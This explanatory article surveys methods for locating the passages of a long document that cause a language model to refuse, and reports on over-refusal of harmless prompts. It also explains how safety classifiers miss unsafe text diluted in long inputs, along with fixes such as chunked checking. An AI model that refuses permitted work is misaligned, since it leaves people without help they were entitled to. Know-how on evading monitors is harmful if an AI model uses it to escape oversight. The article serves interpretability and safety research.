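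Each token of the laboratory report has its own activation, so an investigator could compute 4,000 projections and look for the highest. But researchers usually measure the direction after the user's text, on the special tokens that a chat model's template uses to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the response. *COSMIC* (2025) takes its directions from these tokens because they carry less information about the request's subject and reflect the model's preparation for its first word. A direction that represents refusal well at the end of a prompt may represent something different in the middle of passage 5.

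Attention also spreads the signal to other tokens, so a token's high projection may come from earlier text. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) scores input tokens by how closely their activations match refusal patterns. In three models, the scores were higher for refused requests than for answered ones. The scores therefore track refusal, but removing the highest-scoring tokens might not end it.

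A token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it, so the place where the projection first rises could still be informative. Suppose the projection perfectly tracks how strongly the text so far warrants refusal, and the manager's instruction comes before the report. In the single-trigger and either-trigger cases, the projection rises in passage 5. Passage 12 adds nothing in the either-trigger case because the model would already refuse. In the both-triggers case, the projection stays low until passage 12. An investigator who picked the first rise would miss passage 12 in the either-trigger case and passage 5 in the both-triggers case. If the instruction came after the report, the model would process every passage before the task, and the clearest rise might come only at the end.

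### Where the signal is strongest

Causal tracing tests whether an activation can produce a refusal. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small Qwen model on two prompts that differed in one word, "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" They copied activations from the bomb prompt into the cake prompt, one token position and three layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused the cake question.

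Copying activations from before the word "bomb" had no effect, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. Copying them at "bomb" had an effect starting in the early layers. The effect was strongest in the middle layers at the next token, the question mark, then faded and partly returned at the last token of the prompt. The pattern was similar across 40 pairs of prompts.

In these short prompts, the strongest signal was therefore near the trigger but not on it. Hu and colleagues' results don't show how far from the trigger the signal would appear in a document of thousands of tokens. The method also needs a harmless version of the same prompt. To make one from the laboratory report, an investigator would have to guess which words to replace. If replacing them ended the refusal, the investigator would already have found the trigger, and tracing would show only how its influence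 spread.

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view. These small networks rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They separated refusal features, which are shared by refusals of all kinds of harmful request, from harm features, which are specific to some kinds, such as violence or fraud.

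The refusal features were most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. When the researchers deleted these tokens, both models refused much less often. After a closer look, they attributed this to the abnormal input, not necessarily to the loss of the refusal signal, since the models had been trained to expect the template. Leave-one-out would therefore give the template tokens high scores, and a projection might peak there too. But these tokens are the same in every chat, so they can't explain why the model refuses one document and answers another.

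Harm features act earlier. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed them, activity in the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features, each 100 times larger, reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This suggests that recognizing concepts such as violence in the user's text helps activate a more general refusal signal at the end.

To connect a harm feature to the input, the researchers looked for the non-template token where the feature had the greatest estimated effect on refusal. In one example, a feature for risky behaviour matched the word "overdosing". This method identifies a candidate span as well as a concept. But the published cases are illustrations from short requests, and the researchers didn't measure how often deleting the matching words would end a refusal.

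### Features upstream of refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backward from the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B. As a refusal score, they used the projection of the layer 15 activation at the prompt's last token onto this direction. They computed the score's gradient with respect to the layer 5 activations and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that pointed in a similar direction to the gradient.

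They tried this on three prompts that the model answered but seemed close to refusing. One was about how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium. Its top features included one for infectious diseases, and when the researchers added that feature to the prompt's activations, the model refused and mentioned a "potentially dangerous pathogen". In a prompt about hugging, features for sexual content pushed the model towards refusal, while features for greetings and farewells pushed it away from refusal.

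For the laboratory report, this kind of result could show that the model is treating quality-control strains as a disease threat. It wouldn't identify passage 5, because Lee and colleagues added up the gradients over all the prompt's tokens. Keeping the tokens separate would give a score for each position. But the model already refuses the manager's report, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the gradient would be less informative for such prompts because the refusal score may be saturated.

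The projection may be more useful as a score for removal tests. Like log-odds, it could fall when an investigator removes one of two redundant triggers, even if the model still refuses. Removing each trigger in turn would then reveal both, provided their effects on the projection roughly add up. Each removal still requires a separate run.

### From attention to MLP layers

Each layer of a language model contains an attention step followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so information from passage 5 must pass through attention to reach an MLP at the end of the prompt.

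In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (October 2026), Weng, He and colleagues compared 18 models before and after training to follow instructions. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the output of each step. They also measured how much each step raised the margin of refusal openings over compliance openings. Attention in the early layers carried the clearest information about harmfulness, while the MLPs in the late layers did most to favour a refusal.

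The models could already distinguish harmful prompts before the training, which mainly strengthened the refusal step. The median share of this effect from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. In six models that can reason before answering, the MLPs' push towards refusal stayed weak during the reasoning and appeared just before the answer.

To test whether the two steps were connected, the researchers copied attention outputs from harmful prompts into matched harmless ones. They then restored the original outputs of later MLPs. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts three of the models refused when run without extended reasoning.

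| Model | Original | Attention copied | Later MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first two models, most of the added refusals depended on the later MLPs. Restoring MLPs in randomly chosen later layers also had some effect on the refusal margin, so the process isn't confined to a few layers. The intervention had little effect on the third model, which suggests that the mechanism differs between models.

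These experiments changed activations only at the position just before the response begins, so they identify parts of the network, not a span of the input or a specific concept such as infectious disease. They can still help to classify a mistaken refusal. Harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused had higher harmfulness scores than those they answered, though lower than typical harmful prompts. The MLPs usually contributed more towards refusal on the wrongly refused prompts, too.

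Weng and colleagues used both measurements to decide whether to add a reminder to a prompt, such as one encouraging the model to be helpful. Across eight models, this reduced the refusal rate on previously over-refused prompts from 89% to 56%, but it did not identify which part of any prompt triggered the refusal.

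## How often do the methods find the right words?

In the most direct published test on refusals, SHAP matched human-marked trigger words with an accuracy of 0.82. But the test used single questions, and people had guessed which words were the triggers. Tests on long inputs mostly measure something other than refusals. The results also depend on what counts as a right answer.

### Three standards of correctness

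Researchers can compare a method's highest-scoring words with words people have marked. They can plant a cause in the input and see whether the method finds it. Or they can edit the text the method found and see whether the output changes.

Agreement with people measures plausibility, or how convincing an explanation looks. The other two standards are meant to measure faithfulness, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. An explanation can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful, including when a guard model quotes text to explain its verdict.

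Suppose three methods give different answers in the either-trigger case of the laboratory report, where either passage 5 or passage 12 alone is enough to cause a refusal.

| Method's answer | Would a colleague mark it? | Is it a real cause? | Does rewording it end the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 9 (the needle accident) | Probably | No | No |
| Passage 5 | Perhaps not | Yes | No |
| Passages 5 and 12 | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

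Editing tests can also give contradictory results, as leave-one-out and keep-one-in do when there are two triggers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests, one that removes a method's highest-scoring tokens and one that keeps only those tokens.

None of the standards for checking the methods is fully reliable. People may mark words that had no effect on the model. A document with a planted trigger may also contain a natural one, as did the Wikipedia article on Tupper Lake that counted against ContextCite. An edit may end a refusal by changing something other than the supposed trigger.

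In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) checked whether plausible explanations also do well in editing tests. They used a dataset in which people had marked the words that show how two sentences are related. For each of three models, they compared a method's overlap with these marks to its result in an editing test. All the correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the experiment could have missed a weak correlation but probably not one above 0.14. High agreement with people is therefore little evidence that a method found what influenced the model.

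### Human-marked words in XSB

*Beyond Over-Refusal* introduced the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB), which has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones. Language models wrote the prompts, and the researchers filtered and corrected them by hand. A typical safe prompt asks how to "strangle" a tangle of Christmas lights. Each prompt has a "Focus" label for the words that may cause a refusal.

The researchers compared these labels with the tokens that three methods highlighted for Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP had an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76, and feature ablation (leave-one-out applied to single tokens) 0.71.

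The paper doesn't give the number of cases behind these figures. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of the 340 safe prompts, so it fully or partly refused only about 29. If the figures cover just those 29, each has a standard error of 7 or 8 percentage points, and SHAP's lead over ablation is about three prompts. If they cover all 340, they are more precise, but most of the marked words didn't trigger a refusal.

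The labels are also the same for every model, although models refuse different prompts, so a word that looks like a trigger to a person may have no effect on a given model. Qwen2-VL refused 48% of XSB's questions about historical events, such as the consequences of a massacre, while DeepSeek-R1 refused none. All four models in that comparison answered every request for a definition, including one about a nerve gas.

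Finding the right word is also much easier in a short prompt. If a question has nine words and one of them is marked, a random choice is right 11% of the time. In the laboratory report, the chance of picking one particular token is 1 in 4,000.

*First Token Matters* (2026) reports a less favourable result for integrated gradients on refusals. It used the method to explain the margin between "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first token of the response. In a model trained to follow instructions, the first harmful token in the prompt ranked between fifth and sixth on average, and the highest-scoring structural token scored about twice as high as the highest-scoring harmful one. An investigator who edited only the top-ranked token would often have changed the wrong one. Leaving out the chat template's tokens might improve the ranking.

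### When the cause is missing text

XSB has a multi-turn companion, MS-XSB, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. A scenario might be that the user is translating sentences for a language course. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, but many would be unsafe without it.

DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 70% of the prompts in the first five turns and 56% over all 20 turns. Its rate for turns 6 to 20 was therefore about 51%. Qwen2-VL's rate fell from just under 40% over the first five turns to 27% over all 20.

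The researchers suggest that the models' responses drifted away from what the scenario called for, and that the deviations accumulated. Another possible explanation is the design of the test, in which the models received the scenario only at the first turn. After that, they received the new prompt and up to four of their own most recent responses, so by turn 20 the description that made the prompt safe was no longer in the input.

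A model can therefore refuse because of something the input lacks. Methods that score the words in a document can't identify a missing sentence. To test for one, the quality manager could add a line to the laboratory report explaining that the bacterial strains are standard quality-control materials, and see whether the model still refuses.

### The effect of editing

*Beyond Over-Refusal* also tested whether SHAP's results could prevent refusals. On four Llama models, the researchers tried three ways of reducing the influence of the words SHAP selected. Averaged across models and approaches, compliance rose from 90% to 95% on safe prompts and from 50% to 56% on unsafe prompts.

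The edits removed about half of the mistaken refusals, but also some correct ones. An edit that ends a refusal may show that the edited words mattered, but it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake. Someone still has to judge whether the original request was harmless.

The experiment also did not test edits to randomly chosen words, so some of the improvement may have come from changing the prompt, regardless of which words were changed. The same is true of the repairs by Zhou and colleagues.

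Basu and Chakraborty's test includes random comparisons. It keeps the 20% of tokens that a method scored highest and measures how much of the original prediction survives:

retention = [*s*(kept tokens) − *s*(empty input)] / [*s*(full input) − *s*(empty input)]

Here *s* is the model's score for its original prediction. In the researchers' example, a model judges "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" to be positive with a score of 0.78, which falls to 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and to 0.50 with no text. The two words therefore retain 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the signal. They then try 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that retain less signal than the tokens the method chose, so a method no better than chance wins about 50% of the time.

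Researchers tested attention and gradients on seven models and four tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. When they deleted the remaining tokens, 18 of the 56 combinations of method, model and task had win rates below 50%. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

The results also depended on whether the researchers deleted the remaining tokens or replaced them with tokens from other examples. Replacing them instead of deleting them lowered retention in the movie example from 79% to 39% and, in one case, lowered attention's win rate for a Llama model from 86% to 43%. Changing the procedure moved attention's result across the researchers' threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 comparisons.

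These were classification tasks on texts of at most 512 tokens, so the percentages don't apply to refusals of long documents. The results still show why the quality manager should try neutral replacements as well as deletions, and make the same changes to other passages for comparison.

### The needle test

Zhang and colleagues planted a known cause in longer inputs. They hid a sentence containing the password to an invented place among unrelated essays, then asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored how much each token influenced the answer. They measured success with the hit ratio:

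hit ratio = total score of the system prompt, hidden sentence and question / total score of all tokens

The researchers tested seven existing methods on Llama-2-7B with 500 to 4,000 tokens of text. The table shows results for five of them and for ABO, their own method. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values for tokens. The first row shows the hit ratio when every token has the same score.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
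|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Input times gradient | 12.2% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| ABO | 41.8% | 31.7% | 25.5% | 18.8% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that several methods approach chance beyond 2,000 tokens. This fairly describes the two gradient methods at 4,000 tokens, but AT2 still gave the relevant text 3.5 times the share it would have had if all scores were equal.

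A low hit ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a method ranked the tokens badly. Suppose the hidden sentence has 20 tokens in an input of 4,000, and each scores ten times as much as any other token. Their share of the total is

20 × 10 / (20 × 10 + 3,980 × 1) ≈ 4.8%

The hit ratio from these tokens is only about 5%, although they take the first 20 places in the ranking. Adding more irrelevant text lowers the ratio further without changing the ranking.

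Comparing each result with the one that equal scores would give partly corrects for length. On Mistral-7B, AT2's hit ratio fell from 20% at 1,000 tokens to 6% at 10,000, but the 20% was 2.8 times the equal-score value and the 6% was 7.8 times. By this measure, AT2 separated relevant from irrelevant text better in the longer input.

The hit ratio can also make a method look better than it is, because it counts the system prompt and the question as relevant. A method that gave 40% of its score to the question and nothing to the hidden sentence would have a hit ratio of 40%. Someone looking for a trigger would learn more from how often the right passage ranks first.

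Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and checked whether models could still answer questions about the documents. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 80% of the questions correctly when the tokens were scored by gradient norm, 81% with AT2 and 46% with the equal-score baseline. With 90% removed, it answered 41% correctly with gradient norm, 56% with AT2, 65% with ABO and 4% with the baseline. Gradient norm therefore kept much of the necessary text, despite its poor hit ratios on other models.

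The ranking of the methods also changes with the task. AT2 did better than TokenSHAP at finding words that led to toxic text. But when the researchers replaced one word in each prompt to make the output negative, replacing the word TokenSHAP chose worked 80% of the time, compared with 69% for AT2. Success at finding passwords may likewise be weak evidence that a method can find the words that cause refusals.

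In a conversation, the original cause may be several steps back. For example, an earlier message can lead an AI agent to call a tool, and the tool's result can then affect the agent's answer. *Tokengeist* (2026) tested attribution on agent conversations with known sources. It traced each target to its immediate sources, then traced those sources the same way. With ContextCite, this worked better than a single round of scoring on every measure for all four models. The same approach might help with refusals that build up over several turns, but the experiment didn't test them.

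### Why methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often gave different explanations. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% said they had encountered this problem in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes the results as median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the features identically.

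Methods can disagree without any of them having failed. In the either-trigger case, leave-one-out, Shapley values and keep-one-in measure different things, so they correctly give passage 5 three different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that a relevant feature can become irrelevant when the baseline changes.

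Gradients and removal can also fail for different reasons. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a faithful score must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changed input must resemble what the model saw in training. Gradients can fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes, and removal can fail the second because it produces unusual text.

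If two methods point to different passages of the laboratory report, an investigator should first check that both used the same refusal score and units. Editing each disputed passage is then more informative than averaging the two rankings.

### Impossibility results

Two mathematical results limit what any ranking can show. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up the separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

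They asked whether such scores reveal how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Suppose someone uses a passage's score to decide whether toning it down would affect the refusal score. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it reports an effect when there is one. Its specificity is the probability that it reports no effect when there is none. A coin toss has a value of 0.5 for both, which adds up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any rule based only on the scores, the worst-case values satisfy

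sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

In the worst case, the rule is therefore no better than guessing. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

A small example shows why the attribution scores can fail. Suppose the refusal score depends only on *a*, the strength of passage 5, which ranges from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). One model's refusal score is min(1, 2*a*), which rises to 1 at *a* = 0.5 and stays there. Another's is max(0, 2*a* − 1), which stays at 0 until *a* = 0.5 and then rises to 1. With a baseline of *a* = 0, completeness requires passage 5 to have an attribution of 1 in both models. But lowering *a* from 1 to 0.9 leaves the first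 model's refusal score at 1 and reduces the second's to 0.8, so the attribution can't show whether weakening the passage slightly will lower the refusal score.

The theorem doesn't directly cover deleting a whole passage, because a passage that is either present or absent has only two values. But Shapley values have a similar problem with the laboratory report, where they are the same whether either trigger is enough to cause a refusal or both are needed.

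Most methods do work on linear models, and ordinary gradients correctly describe the effect of a small enough change. The theorem concerns the worst case among many possible models, so it doesn't rule out SHAP working in practice. It is also compatible with SHAP's score of 0.82 on XSB, which measured agreement with human labels.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. They tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images. The experiments didn't include language models.

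They advise defining the question precisely and then answering it by querying the model many times. For a refusal, this means using a ranking to choose which passages to test and basing the conclusion on the tests.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two features are so closely correlated that equally good models can rely on either, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same when developers retrain the model, and put every feature in a definite order. For two interchangeable features, the order can flip in up to half of retrainings. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their solution is to average the scores over many retrained models and report ties.

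Most of their evidence comes from tables of data, so it doesn't show how often the problem affects triggers in documents. But in the either-trigger case, passages 5 and 12 name the same bacterial strains, so a retrained classifier might react more strongly to passage 12 even if the previous version reacted more strongly to passage 5. Reporting the two as tied would avoid reading too much into a small difference in one version.

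### The missing test

No published study appears to compare these methods on refusals of long inputs with known triggers. XSB covers refusals of short prompts, and the needle test uses long inputs but asks for passwords. The "jamming" passages in the tests of TracLLM and AttnTrace made a model withhold answers, but not for safety reasons.

In the closest experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested one method, ContextCite, with one small model on 22 Wikipedia articles. Its success rate was 85%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points because there were so few articles.

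A better test could start with long documents that a system reliably summarizes. Researchers would add harmless passages that cause mistaken refusals, arranged as in the three laboratory cases, and confirm each arrangement by removing the passages separately and together. They could measure how often each method returns exactly the right passages. With 200 documents per arrangement, an accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

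### Comparing the methods

For each method, the table gives either the price of applying it to the 4,000-token laboratory report at Fable 5.2's input rate or the number of ordinary runs of an open model it requires. The columns for the three cases list the passages each method identifies. Attention weights and internal activations depend on the model, so the simplified rules of the laboratory example don't determine their results.

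| Method | Access needed | Cost | Single-trigger | Either-trigger | Both-triggers | Evidence on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Verdicts | 16 trials, 48 cents | 5 | None | 5 and 12 | 0.71 on XSB |
| Keep-one-in | Verdicts | 16 short trials, 3 cents | 5 | 5 and 12 | None | No accuracy figure |
| Shapley values, 100 orders | Verdicts | 1,500 trials, $24 | 5 | 5 and 12 | 5 and 12 | 0.82 on XSB (SHAP) |
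| ContextCite | Token probabilities | 32 runs | 5 | 5 and 12 | 5 and 12 | 85% of 22 articles |
| Bisection | Verdicts | 4 trials, 3 cents | 5 | 5 only | 16, wrongly | None |
| Delta debugging | Verdicts | 5–20 trials, 4–19 cents | 5 | 12 only | 5 and 12 | Repaired 52–86% of refusals of short prompts |
| TracLLM, two passages | Verdicts | About 38 trials, 37 cents | 5 and an irrelevant one | 5 and 12 | 5 and 12 | "Jamming" passages only |
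| Input times gradient | Weights | About 2 runs | 5 | None | 5 and 12 | No accuracy figure |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | Weights | About 200 runs | 5 | 5 and 12 | 5 and 12 | 0.76 on XSB; first harmful token ranked fifth or sixth |
| AttnTrace | Weights, or a substitute model | About 11 runs | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | "Jamming" passages only |
| Refusal direction | Weights | About 1 run | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Tracks refusal, but no accuracy figure for spans |

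## Do safety classifiers work on long inputs?

Most of the guard models tested miss far more unsafe text in long documents than in short ones. The main cause appears to be dilution, since an unsafe passage affects the verdict less when more harmless text surrounds it. Developers can counter this by checking a document in chunks, or by building probes that look for its most suspicious window, but false alarms accumulate as documents get longer. Both approaches also suggest where the trigger is, although the most suspicious window may not contain it.

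### Unsafe samples in neutral text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) took short samples labelled safe or unsafe from 17 existing test sets and surrounded them with Wikipedia text to make documents of between 256 and 32,768 words. The researchers first had a panel of guard models check the Wikipedia text, and discarded every passage that any of the models flagged. The correct label for each document was therefore the sample's label, however much filler surrounded it.

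The test covered 15 configurations of guard models, with some models counted twice because they have a strict and a loose setting. From the shortest documents to the longest, the share of unsafe samples that a guard flags (unsafe recall) fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of safe samples that it passes (safe recall) fell by about 1 point.

| Guard model | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | 32,768 words |
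|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 84% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88% | 80% | 33% | 85% | 95% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 67% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 81% | 80% |

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard performed almost equally well on the shortest documents, so a test on short text would not have predicted how much they differed on long ones. Part of WildGuard's collapse was a formatting failure. At the greatest length, 40% of its outputs contained no readable verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong whatever the correct label, which is why its safe recall also fell. By contrast, safe recall rose with length in 11 of the 15 configurations, as one would expect when a guard flags fewer inputs of every kind.

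The result also holds for filler other than Wikipedia text. The average recall of six guards on unsafe inputs fell by 41 points with real conversations as filler, 35 with program code and 33 with Chinese text.

General models have a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested whether three small models could identify the harmful sentences in numbered lists of unrelated sentences. The lists were up to 6,000 tokens long in the main tests, and recall fell as they grew. The models were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at identifying which ones. Someone who pastes a refused document into a chatbot and asks for the offending passages may therefore get a plausible number of passages but the wrong ones.

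### Length or dilution

Adding filler makes a document longer and reduces the unsafe sample's share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of documents that were just as long but entirely unsafe, by repeating the unsafe sample to fill the whole length.

Average unsafe recall fell from 76% to 25% with neutral filler, but only from 85% to 68% with repetition. This suggests that most of the loss comes from dilution, since the two drops should have been similar if guards simply handled long text badly.

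Repetition isn't a perfect control, because the extra copies give the guard more chances to detect the sample. This may offset some of the drop in recall that length causes, so length could account for more than 18 of the 51 points. But recall was also lower when the sample made up less of the text. For prompts, it was 74% when the sample made up at least half of the words and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%.

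Dilution can also prevent mistaken refusals. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding harmless Wikipedia documents made guard models more likely to give a "safe" verdict, which reduced false alarms on harmless questions but also made the models miss unsafe content. A classifier might therefore flag passage 5 of the laboratory report alone but pass the full report. Keep-one-in would then identify passage 5 as a trigger even though the full report wasn't refused.

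### From attention to verdict

Dilution could result from how attention is calculated. If an attention head gives one token of the unsafe sample a raw score of 5 and 999 other tokens a score of 0, the unsafe sample's token gets 13% of the head's attention. With ten times as many other tokens, it gets 1.5%, even though its raw score is still 5.

Chen and colleagues looked for this in six guard models by measuring attention from the last token of the input, where the guard produces its verdict. The unsafe sample's share of this attention was three to five times smaller in the longest documents than in the shortest. The longest documents were 128 times as long, so the sample's share of attention fell much less than its share of the text. The guards were still picking it out, but less strongly.

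They also measured the margin between the two possible verdicts:

margin = logit of "unsafe" − logit of "safe"

A positive margin produces the verdict "unsafe". On the unsafe samples, the margin shrank as filler increased, and in several models it often fell below zero. When the documents consisted of repeated samples, neither attention nor the margin declined consistently.

Any two quantities that change with length will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. The researchers therefore computed partial correlations, which remove the part that length can explain. Across 48 combinations of model and length, the partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

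Margin and recall are linked almost automatically, because the margin determines the verdict. The correlation between attention and margin is more informative, but it can't show that one causes the other. Better training could give some guards both stronger attention to unsafe text and larger margins. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the figures as consistent with a causal chain, not proof of one.

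The researchers tested this more directly by hiding all the filler from the model's attention in documents of about 8,000 words or more. Unsafe recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they showed the model an equal amount of filler instead of the sample, it classified only 24% of the documents as unsafe. The higher recall therefore depended on the model seeing the sample, not just on the visible text being shorter.

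The other intervention changed attention directly. The researchers selected the 5% of heads whose attention most consistently favoured the sample over the filler. Multiplying these heads' attention to the sample by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads lowered recall slightly. Attention in the selected heads therefore affects the verdict, but the gain is much smaller than the 22 points from hiding the filler. Dilution probably also acts through other heads, or at tokens before the last one.

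This kind of amplification requires knowing where the unsafe sample is. A more practical version divides all the raw scores in the selected heads by a number below 1, which widens the gaps between them. In the example with ten times as many tokens, dividing by 0.5 turns the score of 5 into 10 and raises the token's share of attention from 1.5% to 69%. Across five sets of long texts, this method raised the six guards' average performance by 13 points. Using it requires access to the model's weights.

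### Checking a document in chunks

Chunked detection avoids dilution by giving the guard less text at a time. It cuts the document into chunks of equal length, runs the guard on each, and flags the document if any chunk is judged unsafe. It needs only the guard's verdicts. Chen and colleagues tried chunks of 64 to 512 words, and the method raised average performance on the same five sets by 22 points.

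Each flagged chunk also shows where a trigger is, because the guard classified it without the rest of the document. This is the keep-one-in method, so it finds redundant triggers but misses those that work only in combination.

The version that Chen and colleagues recommend first checks the whole document and accepts the result if it is "unsafe". Otherwise, it chooses a chunk size based on the document's length and whether the text is a prompt or a response, or skips chunking where that worked better in development. It processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single check for the shortest documents and 2.9 times as many for the longest. It barely improved the results of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which already handled long text fairly well.

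The greater cost is in false alarms. If the guard wrongly flags each harmless chunk with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document of *N* chunks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe chunks and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 15% for the sixteen passages of the laboratory report, 26% for 30 chunks and 63% for 100. To keep that chance at 1% for a 30-chunk document, the developer would have to reduce the false-positive rate per chunk to about 0.03%, which would require a stricter threshold that misses more unsafe text.

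The table shows the average false-positive rates that Chen and colleagues measured for six guards when they used one chunk size throughout.

| Document length | 64-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 22% (4 chunks) | 14% (1 chunk) |
| 4,096 words | 44% (64 chunks) | 22% (8 chunks) |
| 32,768 words | 75% (512 chunks) | 35% (64 chunks) |

The false-alarm rates are high even for a single chunk, partly because some of the safe samples came from collections such as XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. At 14% per chunk, the formula predicts that nearly every 64-chunk document would be flagged, but the measured rates grow more slowly. One likely reason is that most chunks contained only Wikipedia text that guard models had already passed. Ordinary documents haven't been filtered this way, so their false alarms could accumulate faster.

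False alarms also make the locations less reliable. Chen and colleagues counted an unsafe document as detected if the guard flagged any of its chunks, including one containing only filler. The false-positive rate rose from 14% for documents with one 512-word chunk to 35% for those with 64 chunks. If errors on the sample and on the filler are independent, the guard flags filler in about 24% of the longest documents. Some detections therefore probably point to the wrong chunk.

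A chunk boundary can also cut a trigger in two. Overlapping chunks solve this for neighbouring sentences, but they require more checks and produce more false alarms. When the trigger's meaning is spread over distant passages, overlap helps only if the chunks are long enough to cover them all. Covering passages 5 and 12 takes at least eight passages per chunk, which brings back some of the dilution.

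Checking the whole document as well as each chunk can catch combinations of passages that no single chunk contains, and comparing the results helps with diagnosis. If the guard flags the whole document but none of its chunks, the cause may be a combination of passages, a trigger split by a chunk boundary, or the document's length. If it flags a chunk but passes the whole document, the surrounding text may have diluted the trigger, or the guard may have correctly classified the chunk as harmless in context.

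### Pooling in activation probes

An activation probe reads the main model's internal activations, usually producing a score for each token. It then has to combine thousands of these into one score for the whole input, a step called pooling. The simplest choice is the mean:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *xⱼ*

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *xⱼ* is the activation at token *j*, and *w* is a list of weights the probe learned in training. Suppose 20 tokens of an unsafe request score 10 each and every other token scores −1. The mean score is about 6.3 in a 30-token input but about −0.9 in a 4,000-token input, so a probe with its threshold at zero would miss the request in the longer one.

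Taking the highest token score would give 10 in both inputs, but a single misleading token can cause a false alarm. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) described this trade-off before researchers applied it to language-model safety.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how well probes work on long inputs. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short inputs only, then tested them on inputs that included very long ones. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of program code.

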